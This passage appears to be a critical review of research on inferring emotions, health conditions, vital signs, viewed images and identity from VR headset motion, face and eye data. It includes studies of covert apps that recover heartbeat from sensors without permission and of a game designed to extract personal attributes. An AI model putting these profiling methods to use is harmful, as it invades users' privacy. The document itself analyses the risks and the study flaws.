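Most of these systems are based on the idea that a small number of basic emotions each produce a characteristic expression, which people everywhere make and recognise. This idea is associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman. The six emotions in the film experiment come from his list.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and three colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for an observer to read the emotion from the face. Anger looks different in different people and situations, and many angry people don't scowl. People also scowl for other reasons, such as when concentrating. In 2021 Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined the results of studies that had recorded both feelings and faces, and found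 that the basic emotions did not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

The argument involves both recall, which is how often an angry person scowls, and precision, which is how often a scowling person is angry. Suppose someone is angry for 40 minutes out of 1,000 and scowls during 30% of those minutes and 5% of the rest. An app that treats every scowl as anger would flag 12 angry minutes and 48 others. Scowling is six times as common when this person is angry, so it is evidence of anger, but four out of five flags would be wrong.

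Other researchers think this kind of criticism is aimed at too simple a theory. In *Mapping the Passions* (2019), Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that people express many more than six emotions, often in blends, and that they do it with the voice and body as well as the face. On this view, it makes sense that a fixed facial pose alone predicts feelings badly. Cowen, Keltner and others later used a neural network to classify expressions in 6 million online videos from 144 countries. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), they reported that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations, such as weddings or fireworks, across the world.

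That is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. It doesn't show what the people in the videos felt, because nobody asked them and the network learned its categories from human raters' judgments. Expressions also depend partly on social expectations, such as the expectation that guests smile at a wedding.

Both sides accept that faces and feelings are related on average. They disagree mainly about how strong and universal the relation is, and whether better measurement and more context would make it strong enough to judge what one person feels at one moment. With the restaurant films, facial readings correlated positively with disgust across viewers, but many strong readings came from people who felt little disgust. The films covered only one emotion and two facial movements, so a richer model might do better. For now, the headset evidence gives little reason to trust an app's inference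 about what a new user feels.

### When the face belongs to an avatar

In a social VR app with face tracking, wearers know that other people will see their expressions on an avatar, so they can use their faces deliberately to control it. Most laboratory studies of faces don't have this complication. Someone may grin at a newcomer to be polite, or exaggerate a frown because a small one doesn't show up on a cartoon animal. The tracker measures these expressions correctly, and they are genuine communication, but they may be poor evidence of the wearer's mood.

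Ortmann and colleagues noticed a version of this in their game. They warn that players could learn which faces earned points and adjust their expressions to suit the scoring model. They add that a player who keeps failing may feel stressed or frustrated while trying to look happy. That moment would still be labeled as happiness, because the label came from the emoji.

The problem is worse on a headset without face cameras. The Quest 3 estimates facial movements from the voice, so a smile in its data is the software's guess about what a speaking face looks like. Any emotion an app infers from that data can only come from the sound of the voice, even if the weights resemble those from real face tracking.

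Inaccurate emotion recognition can still harm people if somebody acts on a wrong result. Nierula and colleagues suggest using emotion recognition to train people for jobs that depend on communication, such as those in healthcare and law enforcement. They also say that the output should be treated as a rough indication that needs human judgment, because the system has no information about the situation or what anyone has said. A busy supervisor might accept the output without applying that judgment. If a trainee scowls when concentrating, the system could report a lot of anger, and would probably do so after every session.

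People may also not realize that a system is reacting to their faces. After the restaurant films, only 4 of the 35 women who answered thought that any film had changed in response to them, while 25 weren't sure and 6 said that none had. When the system had no usable reading, it played the next unused scene in a fixed order, and in 36 of 57 such cases that scene was more disgusting than the one before. A viewer who was already revolted but kept a still face could therefore get something worse, and would have had no reason to think that her face had affected what she saw.

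## Inferring health conditions and vital signs

A model that infers "health" from headset data may be predicting how people describe themselves in a questionnaire, whether a clinician has diagnosed them with a condition, or what a medical instrument would measure. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Many people call themselves anxious without having an anxiety disorder, and a player's heart may be beating fast only because of exertion in the game.

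### Health as people describe it

Jarin and colleagues took their health labels from a survey that participants filled in after the VR sessions. They asked people to rate their physical fitness and report whether they had experienced stress during the study. The survey also covered anxiety, fear of heights and motion sickness. The paper doesn't explain whether "anxiety" meant a diagnosed disorder, a tendency to worry or nervousness on the day. Nobody reported a mental or physical disability, so the study has no results for either.

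The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores across the seven types of app, as percentages. As before, the constant guess is scored on the more common answer, and its score would be half as high if macro-averaged.

| Attribute | Answers | Constant guess | Body motion | Hand joints | Facial expression | Eye gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 13 yes, 4 no | 87 | 81 to 90 | 72 to 90 | 82 to 94 | 46 to 69 |
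| Anxiety | 9 yes, 11 no | 71 | 65 to 87 | 54 to 82 | 65 to 82 | 51 to 66 |
| Fear of heights | 9 yes, 10 no | 69 | 59 to 81 | 65 to 85 | 55 to 73 | 37 to 62 |
| Physical fitness | 9 fit, 9 unfit | 67 | 65 to 86 | 63 to 82 | 45 to 65 | 38 to 67 |
| Motion sickness | 6 yes, 13 no | 81 | 45 to 70 | 53 to 89 | 40 to 55 | 42 to 54 |

The stress scores are high but barely change from app to app, which is odd if the models are detecting stress. With controllers, they range from 81 in Beat Saber to 90 in the flight simulators, and the social worlds score 88. Each participant gave one answer for the whole study, so a "stressed" participant has the same label when playing chess as when flying a fighter jet. To score well in every app, a model has to find something that distinguishes the 13 stressed participants from the other four. That could be tension, but with only four people in the second group,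 it could easily be something unrelated to stress.

In the apps where stress and anxiety were easiest to infer from body motion, the models relied mainly on how the head and controllers turned and on movement forwards and backwards, and little on body measurements such as height. This fits the idea that tense people move differently, but people who are new to VR also move differently. The facial results are harder to interpret. In the social apps, the best features for inferring stress were those labelled "disgust" and "surprise", which may again reflect who talked most.

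In a flight simulator, the F1 score for inferring fear of heights was 81 with controllers and 85 with bare hands. Body motion also gave a score of 81 in the object-handling apps, in which participants tidied a virtual office and moved chess pieces. The score was 74 in the gorilla game, which involves climbing tall structures and jumping off them. Jarin and colleagues suggest that the activity in apps with an obvious trigger, such as the flight simulator, brings out the signal. But if the models do about as well when people are handling objects, they have probably found some other difference between people with and without the fear.

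The motion sickness results are the strangest. Hand joints scored higher than body motion in all seven types of app, with an average of 74 against 55, though there is no obvious reason why fingers should reveal nausea better than the head. The order of the sessions might explain this. By the time participants switched from controllers to bare hands, anyone prone to sickness had already spent several minutes in the app and may have started to move cautiously. Repeating the experiment with the order reversed would test this explanation. The result could also be due to chance, since only six people reported motion sickness. The hand-joint averages for anxiety, fear of heights, fitness and motion sickness all fall between 71 and 75, close to the suspiciously uniform averages for sex, age and marital status.

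Facial data was poor at inferring fitness. This result does make sense, since it's hard to think of a reason why facial data would be good at it.

### A larger survey and a broader question

Nair and colleagues asked Beat Saber players whether they had ever been diagnosed with a mental disability "or other mental health condition", and asked the same about physical health. These answers are closer to medical facts than self-ratings are, but nobody checked them, and the categories are very broad. A yes to the first question could mean autism or a single episode of depression ten years ago, and a yes to the second could mean asthma or a missing finger.

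Guessing would again be right half the time.

| Attribute | Players classified correctly | Single recordings classified correctly | Chance that guessing would do as well, per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mental disability or condition | 63.0% | 52.6% | Under 1% |
| Any physical disability or condition | 62.0% | 54.5% | 1% |
| COVID-19 in the past year | 55.0% | 54.4% | 14% |
| Physical fitness | 55.0% | 54.2% | 16% |
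| Colour blindness | 52.0% | 50.4% | 38% |

The results for mental and physical conditions are probably better than chance, but each comes from only 100 tests, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from the low fifties to the low seventies percent. The results also depend on many recordings of the same person, which someone could get by downloading 100 of them from the leaderboard. From the opening seconds of one song, the model for mental conditions was right 52.6% of the time, so a stranger who watches somebody play once learns almost nothing.

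It isn't clear what the models picked up on. Older people are more likely to say yes when asked if they have "ever" had a diagnosis, and age was one of the easier things to infer from these recordings, so the models may have picked up on age. The results could also reflect who chose to answer.

The two studies got different results for fitness. Jarin and colleagues inferred it from body motion in Beat Saber with an F1 score of 86, while the larger survey could not distinguish fit from unfit players better than chance. The survey had usable fitness answers from 78 people, and the researchers set 40 aside for testing and for choosing the best version of the model, which left only 38 for training. But weight had only 98 usable answers and foot size 91, and the models were correct for 85% of players on both. Body size is evidently much easier to infer from the game than fitness.

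Headset height was a leading feature in the smaller study's fitness model. Height is an odd measure of fitness, but it would predict self-rated fitness well enough in a group of 20 if the taller people happened to rate themselves as fitter. These self-ratings may also be a problem, because the survey offered answers from "far below average" to "far above average", and a player who swings sabers for hours every week may have an unusual idea of average.

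### Tests designed to detect cognitive decline

Clinical studies have better labels because a specialist confirms who has a condition. The researchers compare those patients with people who don't have it. They usually report sensitivity (also called recall), the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test does not flag.

Clinicians have tried VR tasks with people who have autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or Parkinson's disease. Cognitive decline is a particularly useful case because its main symptoms are in memory and thinking, which movement can reveal only indirectly. Much of this research concerns mild cognitive impairment, in which memory or thinking is worse than expected for a person's age but everyday life is still largely normal.

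*Virtual daily living test to screen for mild cognitive impairment* (2017) describes a test that records people's movements while they carry out complex everyday tasks in an immersive virtual scene. The researchers identified head speed and dominant-hand speed as useful measures, though neither was associated with participants' results on a conventional neuropsychological test. Overall, the two tests were moderately correlated, which the researchers take as a sign that the virtual test adds information. That may be right, but speeds that don't track memory or reasoning scores might also reflect stiff joints, poor eyesight or unease in a headset.

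Navigation is a more direct test, because Alzheimer's disease affects it early. In 2019 Howett and others used an immersive VR task in which people had to keep track of their position from their own movement. Performance on the task was better than standard cognitive tests at predicting whether patients had biological markers of the disease.

Across 29 studies, VR tests for mild cognitive impairment had a pooled sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 89%. These averages are only a rough guide because the studies used very different methods, and the tests varied in how immersive they were. In clinical papers, "virtual reality" often means a game on a screen. *Immersive Technologies for Cognitive Rehabilitation in Dementia and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026), a systematic review, found that treatments combining mental and physical exercise mostly used screens with motion tracking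 or exercise machines. Accuracy measured with that equipment is very weak evidence of how accurately a consumer headset could detect impairment.

The study closest to ordinary headset use is much smaller, with only 13 participants, all older adults living in the community. *Development of Classifiers to Determine Factors Associated With Older Adult's Cognitive Functions* (Munoz and others, 2025) used only the head movements that the headset recorded while they played a game. Models trained on this data predicted how the players experienced the game and factors related to their cognitive function. The sample is too small to establish a useful sensitivity or specificity for any diagnosis.

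Some research described as dementia screening has not yet involved anyone with dementia. In *Triggering Postural Movements With Virtual Reality Technology*, Imaoka, Saba and colleagues (2020) built a balance test that makes people sway forwards and backwards. They hope it will eventually help diagnose dementia early. So far they have compared 14 healthy people with an average age of 73 and 15 healthy people averaging 25, in 22 conditions. Any difference between those groups would be an effect of age, so the experiment can't show whether the test separates disease from healthy ageing.

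### Why a clinical test doesn't turn a game into one

A clinical task is designed to strain the ability that the disease damages. Everyone gets the same instructions, and a supervisor makes sure they understand them. Beat Saber puts little strain on memory because it shows the player every block just before it has to be hit. Someone with early memory loss might play quite well, especially after years of practice. Another player might be slow because of arthritis, tiredness, a cramped room or a pet in the way. A clinician can ask about these causes, but an app that records only movement can't reliably tell them apart.

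People in clinical studies also differ from people who play games. In *Possibility of screening for mild cognitive impairment*, a study of an eye-tracking test, researchers recruited 152 patients who had gone to one of three medical institutions mainly because of memory loss. They excluded nine whose drooping eyelids or misaligned eyes made the equipment hard to calibrate. Of the remaining 143, 37 had Alzheimer's disease, 84 had mild cognitive impairment and 22 were healthy, so 85% had one of the two conditions.

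That proportion has a huge effect on what a positive result means. If a share p of a group has a condition, the share of flagged people who really have it is:

p × sensitivity ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

Take a hypothetical test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and use it on that clinic's patients and on 1,000 players of whom 5% have the condition:

| Group | Have the condition | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who have it |
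|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 clinic patients | 121 | 97 | 4 | 96% |
| 1,000 players | 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |

The test is equally good in both rows. It wrongly flags 190 players because there are so many healthy players. For half of the flagged players to be true cases, the test would need to clear about 96% of the healthy ones.

If the pooled clinical figures of 88% and 89% held outside the clinic, the share of flagged players who have the condition would rise from 17% to about 29%. An accuracy of 63% for both groups, like the Beat Saber result for mental conditions, would give a share of only 8%, compared with 5% for a player picked at random.

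A 17% chance is still more than three times the 5% chance before the test, and people the test clears have only a 1.3% chance. A doctor could use this result to send flagged patients for a more thorough examination, but a hidden test in a game has no such follow-up. The 190 healthy players it flags don't know about the guess, so they can't correct it, and playing for longer won't necessarily help them.

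Real tests rarely stay as accurate in new groups of people as this example assumes. Sensitivity tends to fall when the patients have milder symptoms, and specificity tends to fall when the comparison group includes people with other illnesses that affect movement. To show that a game can detect a condition, researchers would have to record ordinary players, have clinicians examine them all afterwards, and count the model's mistakes.

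### Breathing and heartbeat from headset vibration

Vital signs are easier to check, because researchers can compare the model's output with a medical sensor worn at the same moment. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *FaceReader*, tried to recover breathing and heartbeat from a headset that has no sensor for either. (They are not the team that built the REFA face tracker.)

A headset presses tightly against the face, so it shakes slightly as the nose widens and narrows with each breath and as each heartbeat pushes blood through the vessels under the skin. Its accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, and its gyroscope, which measures turning, can register the shaking. The headset uses these sensors to track the head, and Zhang and colleagues built apps that recorded the sensors' readings without asking the user for permission.

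The signal is much smaller than ordinary head movement, so the method has to dig it out in stages:

- Two filters separate the readings by rhythm. One keeps 0.1 to 0.5 cycles a second, or 6 to 30 breaths a minute. The other keeps 0.8 to 3 cycles a second, or 48 to 180 heartbeats a minute.
- When the readings contain too much energy to come from the face alone, another filter tries to remove body movement. It favours regular rhythms that look like breathing or a pulse.
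- The software calculates speed and displacement from the acceleration, and a neural network turns all three into a clean wave. The researchers trained it on other people, who wore a breathing belt and an optical pulse sensor along with the headset.
- The strongest rhythm in the wave gives the rate. A peak at 1.2 cycles a second, for example, means 72 heartbeats a minute.

Zhang and colleagues tested each person with a network trained on the others, and reported errors below these figures:

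| Headset | People | Breathing error, breaths a minute | Heart rate error, beats a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest | 13 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| HTC Vive Pro Eye | 11 | 0.87 | 3.62 |
| Google Cardboard with a phone | 10 | 1.50 | 2.75 |

These errors are small for a device that wasn't designed to measure a pulse, but the tests involved little movement. People sat or stood to watch a one-minute video, browsed a web page with the controllers, or walked two metres. A rhythm game would be a hard case because its movements are regular, like a heartbeat. A player who bobs along to a song at 120 beats a minute moves their head twice a second, which is in the middle of the range that the heartbeat filter keeps.

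The method also needs more than the body motion data described so far. The Quest and Vive supplied 1,000 sensor readings a second, while an app normally receives the headset's position 60 to 144 times a second. The slower rate is enough to capture a pulse in principle, but the position data has already gone through the headset's tracking software, and archived game recordings may not preserve such tiny movements. The FaceReader results therefore apply to an app running on the headset, and don't show that another player could measure someone's pulse from their avatar's movements.

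### What the vital signs were used to infer

Zhang and colleagues also inferred sex from the recovered signals, using data from 27 people on the Quest, 25 on the Vive and 15 on the Cardboard. When the model was tested on a different app and different people from those in its training data, accuracy was 91% on the Quest, 93% on the Vive and 85% on the Cardboard. Calling everyone male would have been right about 70%, 68% and 53% of the time. The gain looks real, but the researchers measured accuracy per sample instead of per person, and the Quest and Vive groups each included only eight women. Face shape also affects how the headset fits and shakes, so heart and lung signals may not account for all of the accuracy.

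The signals also identified people. A week after training, the model correctly identified which known user was wearing the Quest in 92% of breathing samples and 95% of heartbeat samples.

Body fat is the most clearly medical of the inferences and the least convincing. Ten people used a consumer body-fat scale for a month, with readings from 7.8% to 28.9%. The model's errors ranged from 4.4 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the headset and the signal. The abstract calls the best figure "remarkably low", but guessing the midpoint of the readings for everyone would do nearly as well, with an average error of about 5.3 points if the readings were spread evenly.

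None of this detects disease. A pulse of 95 may come from exercise, coffee, fright or a heart problem, and FaceReader can't distinguish between them. An app could infer more by tracking how quickly the pulse settles after a hard level, or by comparing the same person's resting pulse over several months, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether either would reveal a condition. They warn that insurers could use such data to set prices. *BPSniff* (2025), from an overlapping group of researchers, later used the same kind of sensor to infer blood pressure.

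### A claim about brain activity

*When VR Meets BCI* (Ni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim in this area, that headset vibrations can reveal what is going on in the wearer's brain. A BCI, or brain-computer interface, is a device that reads signals from the brain. The paper's system, BraveSpy, generates imitation brain signals from motion readings and uses them to infer which of 40 kinds of picture a person is looking at, such as a cat, a butterfly or a kayak.

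To build the system, the researchers recorded the brain activity of 25 participants, who wore a headband with one electrode on the forehead and a reference clip on the ear while the headset recorded its own motion. The headband recorded an electroencephalogram (EEG), a measure of the faint electrical brain activity that reaches the scalp. A neural network learned to convert a chart of the motion frequencies into a chart of the EEG frequencies. Another model then turned the artificial EEG into a picture, which the researchers counted as correct if it belonged to the same class as the picture on the display. Once trained, the system needs only the motion readings from its target.

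Ni and colleagues propose that pupil responses explain the link. A picture makes the pupils widen or narrow, the muscles involved cause small vibrations around the eyes, and the headset picks these up. Pupil responses are also correlated with EEG. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that an accelerometer measures mechanical vibration and can't measure electrical activity in the brain.

With 40 equally common classes, guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

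| Test | Correct class from motion alone | Correct class after conversion to artificial EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mixed at random | 41.0% | 67.2% |
| Training and test sessions at least a week apart | 35.8% | 59.6% |
| Four people absent from training | – | 48.4% to 62.3% |

The figures for new people are the most relevant to data from a stranger's headset, and they're far above chance. Performance fell to about 52% on headsets from Pico and HTC, and to 40% when the sensor took 100 readings a second instead of 500.

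Converting motion to artificial EEG greatly improved the results, but this doesn't rule out a model that relies only on head movement, as Ni and colleagues argue it does. The network calculates the artificial EEG from the motion readings, so any information in it about the current picture must already have been in those readings. Training with real EEG may have taught the network which parts of the vibration to keep, which would explain the improvement even if the headset hadn't picked up a brain signal.

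Forehead EEG also picks up blinks strongly, and Ni and colleagues note that blinks shake the headset too. The network could therefore have learned a good deal about facial movement from data labelled as brain activity.

The experiment also can't separate what people perceived from what the headset displayed. In the paper's example of the difference, someone looking at a scene full of cats and dogs may notice only one black cat. But participants saw pictures from known classes, and the model was scored against the class displayed. A bright picture narrows the pupils whatever the viewer is thinking about, so the model may have learned to recognise brightness or contrast. When the researchers dimmed the display to a quarter of its full brightness, accuracy fell from 67% to 47%, which is consistent with the model relying on the eyes' response to light. A stronger test would show a cat and a dog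 together, ask each person to attend to one of them, and check whether the model could identify which one.

The more practical risk comes from an app running in the background while the wearer does something else, since an app that displays a picture doesn't need vibrations to identify it. The websites someone visits could reveal more about their health than their heartbeat does, and Ni and colleagues used the same method to infer which of 50 websites a person had opened. It was right 86% of the time in sessions at least a week apart and between 83% and 89% of the time for the four new people.

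## Combining sensors, linking sessions and building apps that probe

Most of the inferences so far relied on data from one sensor group, recorded while people used an ordinary app. An observer might learn more by combining sensor groups, linking recordings of the same person, or building an app with tasks designed to reveal the information.

### Adding the face to body motion

Jarin and colleagues also trained models on body motion and facial expression data together. A social app could plausibly have both, since it needs them to animate an avatar. Body motion is harder to combine with hand-joint data, because people use either the controllers or their bare hands.

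They report that adding facial data to body motion data raised F1 scores by 8 to 30 points when inferring fear of heights, motion sickness and some interests and behaviours, but made no difference when inferring body measurements. The table gives percentages averaged across the seven types of app.

| Attribute | Body motion | Face | Eye gaze | Body motion and face | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
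| Motion sickness | 55 | 47 | 49 | 69 | 59 |
| Emotional stability | 71 | 72 | 48 | 82 | 82 |
| Physical fitness | 77 | 58 | 53 | 84 | 53 |
| Fear of heights | 71 | 62 | 52 | 74 | 71 |
| Sex | 83 | 71 | 61 | 85 | 85 |
| Age | 68 | 76 | 55 | 77 | 78 |
| Ethnicity | 65 | 82 | 56 | 79 | 80 |
| Anxiety | 74 | 73 | 59 | 73 | 74 |

A gain over body motion alone can be misleading, because facial data may account for all of it. In the shooting apps, adding facial data raised the score for tolerance of violence from 42 to 77, but facial data alone scored 75. Across all 29 attributes and seven types of app, the combined models averaged about 5 points more than body motion, but only about 1 point more than whichever of the two groups did better alone. They beat the better group in 97 of 203 cases and did worse in 78. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of combining the groups, since the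 higher of two noisy scores is partly luck and an observer may not know in advance which group will do better.

Motion sickness and emotional stability are the best cases for combining sensors. For motion sickness, the combined score was higher than the score from either sensor alone in all seven types of app. But all seven results rely on the same six people with motion sickness, so they confirm one another less than they seem to.

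Extra data can also make a model worse. Adding face data lowered the score for fear of heights in the object-handling apps from 81 to 68. The combined models had 485 features and learned from only 16 people at a time, so they had more chance patterns to pick up. Adding face data also changed some scores for body measurements, though it is hard to see why it would. The score for arm length in the archery app rose from 49 to 75, and the score for weight in the shooting apps fell from 80 to 40.

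### What eye gaze adds

Eye gaze was the weakest sensor group on its own, scoring an average of 52 across all attributes and apps, compared with 69 for body motion. Jarin and colleagues report that adding eye gaze to the other two groups raised some scores by 2 to 5 points.

The fitness scores for all three groups together are almost certainly a mistake. Across the seven types of app they are 53, 57, 52, 67, 48, 58 and 38, the same as the scores for eye gaze alone, so somebody probably copied the wrong row into the table. If the scores were right, adding eye gaze would have lowered the fitness model's score by 30 points.

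The average score for the 28 attributes other than fitness was 73 both with and without eye gaze. Some of those scores may not be new measurements, because all 35 scores for height, weight, BMI, arm length and face length are identical in the two-sensor and three-sensor tables. Retraining the models with 46 more features should have changed at least a few of them.

Eye gaze is much better for identification. In *BehaVR*, Jarin and colleagues identified their 20 participants from eye gaze with 70% to 95% accuracy, depending on the app, and from hand joints with 35% to 90%. The most useful gaze features compared the left eye with the right, and including them improved accuracy by about 20 points on average.

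### Recognising the same person again

An observer who can recognise a person by their movements can add each new guess about them to the same profile. An app developer can usually link sessions by account name instead, so recognition from movement matters when someone opens a second account, shares a headset or appears in a dataset with the names removed. Ibragimov and colleagues point out that a new avatar and username don't change how users move, though users may assume these are enough to hide them.

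Researchers have linked sessions within a single game on a large scale, using a model that could identify one Beat Saber player among more than 55,000. *The Unprecedented Risks and Opportunities of Extended Reality Motion Data* (Nair, 2023) reports that the model trained on five minutes of play from each person and reached 94% accuracy with 100 seconds of new movement, or 73% with 10 seconds. However, it used movement relative to virtual objects in the game, such as flying blocks, that most apps don't have.

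*BehaVR* tested recognition under a wider range of conditions, with participants using each of 20 apps twice. It trained models on the first session and tested them on the second. Facial data identified at least 19 of the 20 people in 17 apps, and body motion did so in 14. When the second session used a different song, virtual room or difficulty level, body motion still identified 80% to 100% of people in the five apps tested. All the apps together took five to six hours per person, so these results are weak evidence that someone would still be recognisable a year later.

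Recognition was less reliable in an app that the model had not trained on. Body motion identified 75% to 95% of people if the new app was of a similar type, but only 0% to 50% if it was not. Facial data did better, identifying 70% to 100% of people in similar apps and mostly 20% to 65% in different ones. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

Schach, Rack and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-Based User Identification across XR and Metaverse Applications*, studied this problem with more people. They recorded 49 people in five apps: two rhythm games, two shooting games and a conversation with an experimenter in a shared virtual room. Everyone stood throughout and spent 10 to 15 minutes in each app.

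Their most successful model converted each 15-second stretch of movement into a list of 480 numbers. Training made lists from the same person more similar and lists from different people less similar. To identify somebody, the researchers compared that person's list with lists from known people and picked the closest, so the method could be used on people who were not in the training data. They trained the model on 23 people, used nine to choose its settings and tested it on the other 17.

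| Test on 17 new people | Same app | Different app | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 15-second stretch | 83.1% | 18.0% | 5.9% |
| Vote over ten minutes | 100% | 30.8% | 5.9% |
| Right person among the top three after ten minutes | 100% | 56.0% | 17.6% |

Accuracy varied with how similar the apps were. After ten minutes, it was above 50% between the two shooting games and 9.0% for the worst pair of apps. Schach and colleagues also cite a study by Sara Baldoni and others that reached about 30% accuracy across two apps.

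These figures may understate what a determined observer could do. Schach and colleagues removed the headset's position from the data so that the model would rely on movement, which also removed the wearer's height. Their participants stood in every app and ranged from 161 to 191 centimetres tall, so height would have ruled out many wrong candidates. Height would be less useful in apps that people use sitting down.

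Schach and colleagues think recognition across apps is at most a moderate threat at present. In a journal version with the same title, Schach, Rack and colleagues (2026) add that the risk is likely to grow rapidly as models get better at generalising.

### When repeated guesses help

Suppose a model guesses whether someone is under 30 and is right 60% of the time. An observer links many sessions from the same person and takes a majority vote. How much this helps depends on why the model makes mistakes:

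| Guesses in the vote | Mistakes are independent | Model is always wrong about the same 40% of people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 60% |
| 25 | 85% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

In the middle column, mistakes are independent from one session to the next, so they gradually cancel out. Such mistakes might come from brief tracking faults or from what the player happened to be doing. In the last column, mistakes come from a lasting trait of the person, such as being tall for a woman when the model infers sex from height.

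The same calculation applies to measurements. If each session gives an estimate of height with a typical error of σ, and the errors in any two sessions have a correlation of r, the typical error of the average over n sessions is:

σ × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

If each session's estimate has a typical error of 4 centimetres and the errors are uncorrelated between sessions, averaging 16 sessions reduces the error to 1 centimetre. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the player always wears the same thick-soled shoes, averaging 16 sessions reduces the error only to 2.9 centimetres, and no number of sessions can bring it below 2.8.

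The votes in the Schach study show both situations. Ten minutes contains 40 separate 15-second stretches. If the model had an independent 18% chance of choosing the right person each time, and its mistakes were spread evenly over the other 16 people, a vote would find the right person about four times in five. The actual figure across apps was 30.8%, so the model must have kept choosing the same wrong people. Voting lowered accuracy for at least one pair of apps, since the lowest accuracy for any pair was 10.5% on single stretches but 9.0% after voting. Within the same app, voting removed all the mistakes.

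An observer therefore gains more from different kinds of evidence than from more of the same kind. A standing game might reveal someone's height and a shooting game their reaction time, and there is little reason to expect the errors in those two measurements to be correlated. Jarin and colleagues warn that an attacker could build a profile across apps this way, though they did not test how accurate it would be.

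Movement links sessions less reliably between apps than within one app, even though sessions from different apps provide more varied evidence. An observer who used the Schach model to match everyone across apps would attach more than two-thirds of the new guesses to the wrong person. A company that already has an account name for each user doesn't have this problem.

### An escape room that collects personal data

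An ordinary game shows only what players happen to do, but a designer who wants to learn something about them can add a task that reveals it.

*Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, by Vivek Nair and three others, tested this idea with 50 players. They played an escape game set in a virtual office, where solving a puzzle gave them a password to the next room. Some rooms served only to teach the rules or disguise the purpose of the others. The researchers inferred more than 25 attributes from 10 to 20 minutes of play.

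| What the game did | What the researchers inferred | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Had players copy poses | Arm span | Positions of the controllers |
| Had players squat | Low physical fitness | Height of the headset |
| Had players respond to a visual signal | Reaction time | Timing of a button press |
| Showed text and coloured patterns | Eyesight, colour blindness, languages | Spoken answers and where the player looked |
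| Set memory and attention puzzles | Score on a cognitive test | Spoken answers |
| Had players say passwords aloud | Sex and ethnicity, with other clues | Voice |
| Measured network delays | Approximate location | Internet connection |
| Checked the equipment | Headset model, power of the computer | Device information |

Only the first two rows depend mainly on the body motion data described earlier. Much of the rest would work in a game without motion tracking, although VR makes it easier to control what the player sees and does.

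Probing helped most with facts that ordinary play barely reveals. Colour blindness, for example, was almost impossible to infer from Beat Saber recordings. In the escape room, a puzzle with one answer for people with typical colour vision and another for people with red-green colour blindness classified everyone correctly. A group of 50 would usually include only two or three people with the condition, so the result isn't a precise estimate of accuracy, but the method is basically a standard eye test and there is no reason to doubt that it works.

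The game estimated height to within 5 centimetres for 76% of players and arm span to within 7 centimetres for 78%. The researchers could not estimate the length of each arm separately because they had no reliable centre point to measure from. Given these results, the perfect score that Jarin and colleagues reported for estimating height in Beat Saber, with the same 5-centimetre margin, looks optimistic.

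The memory and attention puzzles came from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test that doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. In the game, 94% of players scored within two points of their score on the paper version. Everyone took both versions on the same visit, so this is good evidence that the test still works in VR, but not that the game could diagnose dementia.

### Which of its results depend on movement

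The most striking results are for demographics, but they rely heavily on sources other than movement. The game identified the player's sex with 98% accuracy, but a voice model had already achieved the same accuracy from speech alone. Voice alone identified ethnicity with 66% accuracy, and adding language and height raised this to 98%. Neither result is comparable with those of the Beat Saber survey, which used only movement.

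For handedness, the reported accuracy of 96% sounds impressive until one learns that 94% of the players were right-handed.

The result for age is difficult to believe. The researchers say they estimated every player's age to within a year and a half, in a group aged 18 to 64, from eyesight, reaction time, height, cognitive score and time taken to finish. These measures change with age, but they vary far too much between people of the same age to separate a 24-year-old from a 27-year-old. The researchers kept test players out of the training data, but their software searched through many models and inputs, and with only 50 people such a search can find a combination that fits the group by luck.

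They also report identifying disabilities with 100% accuracy, but only one player reported a physical disability and three reported a mental one. One player is too few to show that a model has learned to recognise physical disability, because that player was either in the training group, leaving nobody with a physical disability to test the model on, or in the test group, leaving no example to train it on.

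The study also relied on the researchers to listen for the passwords, press a key to move players to the next room and record some of the data by hand. Speech recognition could automate most of this. For the eyesight puzzles, the researchers asked players to remove their glasses or contact lenses, which a commercial game could hardly do without raising suspicion.

The players knew that the game would collect personal information, but they did not learn which attributes until afterwards. When the researchers asked them to guess, nobody correctly named more than three. Even a player who knew the full list would have trouble withholding some of the information, because the action that solved the puzzle often revealed it too.

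An app's developer has the most freedom to set such tasks, but other users can set some too. In a shared world, one user could suggest a game of copying poses, or hold up a sign and see who can read it. That user wouldn't need precise movement data to notice that someone had read the sign.

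## What platforms disclose and what users understand

Even a game built to collect personal data, like the escape room, gets its motion readings from the headset's software. The company that makes the software can require apps to ask the wearer's permission, set rules for developers, or pass the data on without doing either. Companies restrict face and eye data most tightly, but the best-supported inference, height, needs only the headset's position.

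### Which signals need permission

Meta's Quest, ByteDance's Pico and Android XR headsets all use the permission system of Google's Android. An app lists the permissions it wants in a file called a manifest. For data that Android classes as "dangerous", the app also needs a runtime permission, which it requests while running and the wearer allows or refuses in a dialog box.

On a Quest, an app must ask the wearer for permission at runtime to track the face or the eyes. For body tracking, the app only has to list the feature in its manifest, and the wearer never sees a request, according to Meta's undated *Movement SDK OpenXR API Reference*. The body tracker supplies 70 joints, 52 of them in the hands, along with the scale and proportions of the wearer's skeleton. These are estimates, but an app can read them instead of working out body size from the height of the headset.

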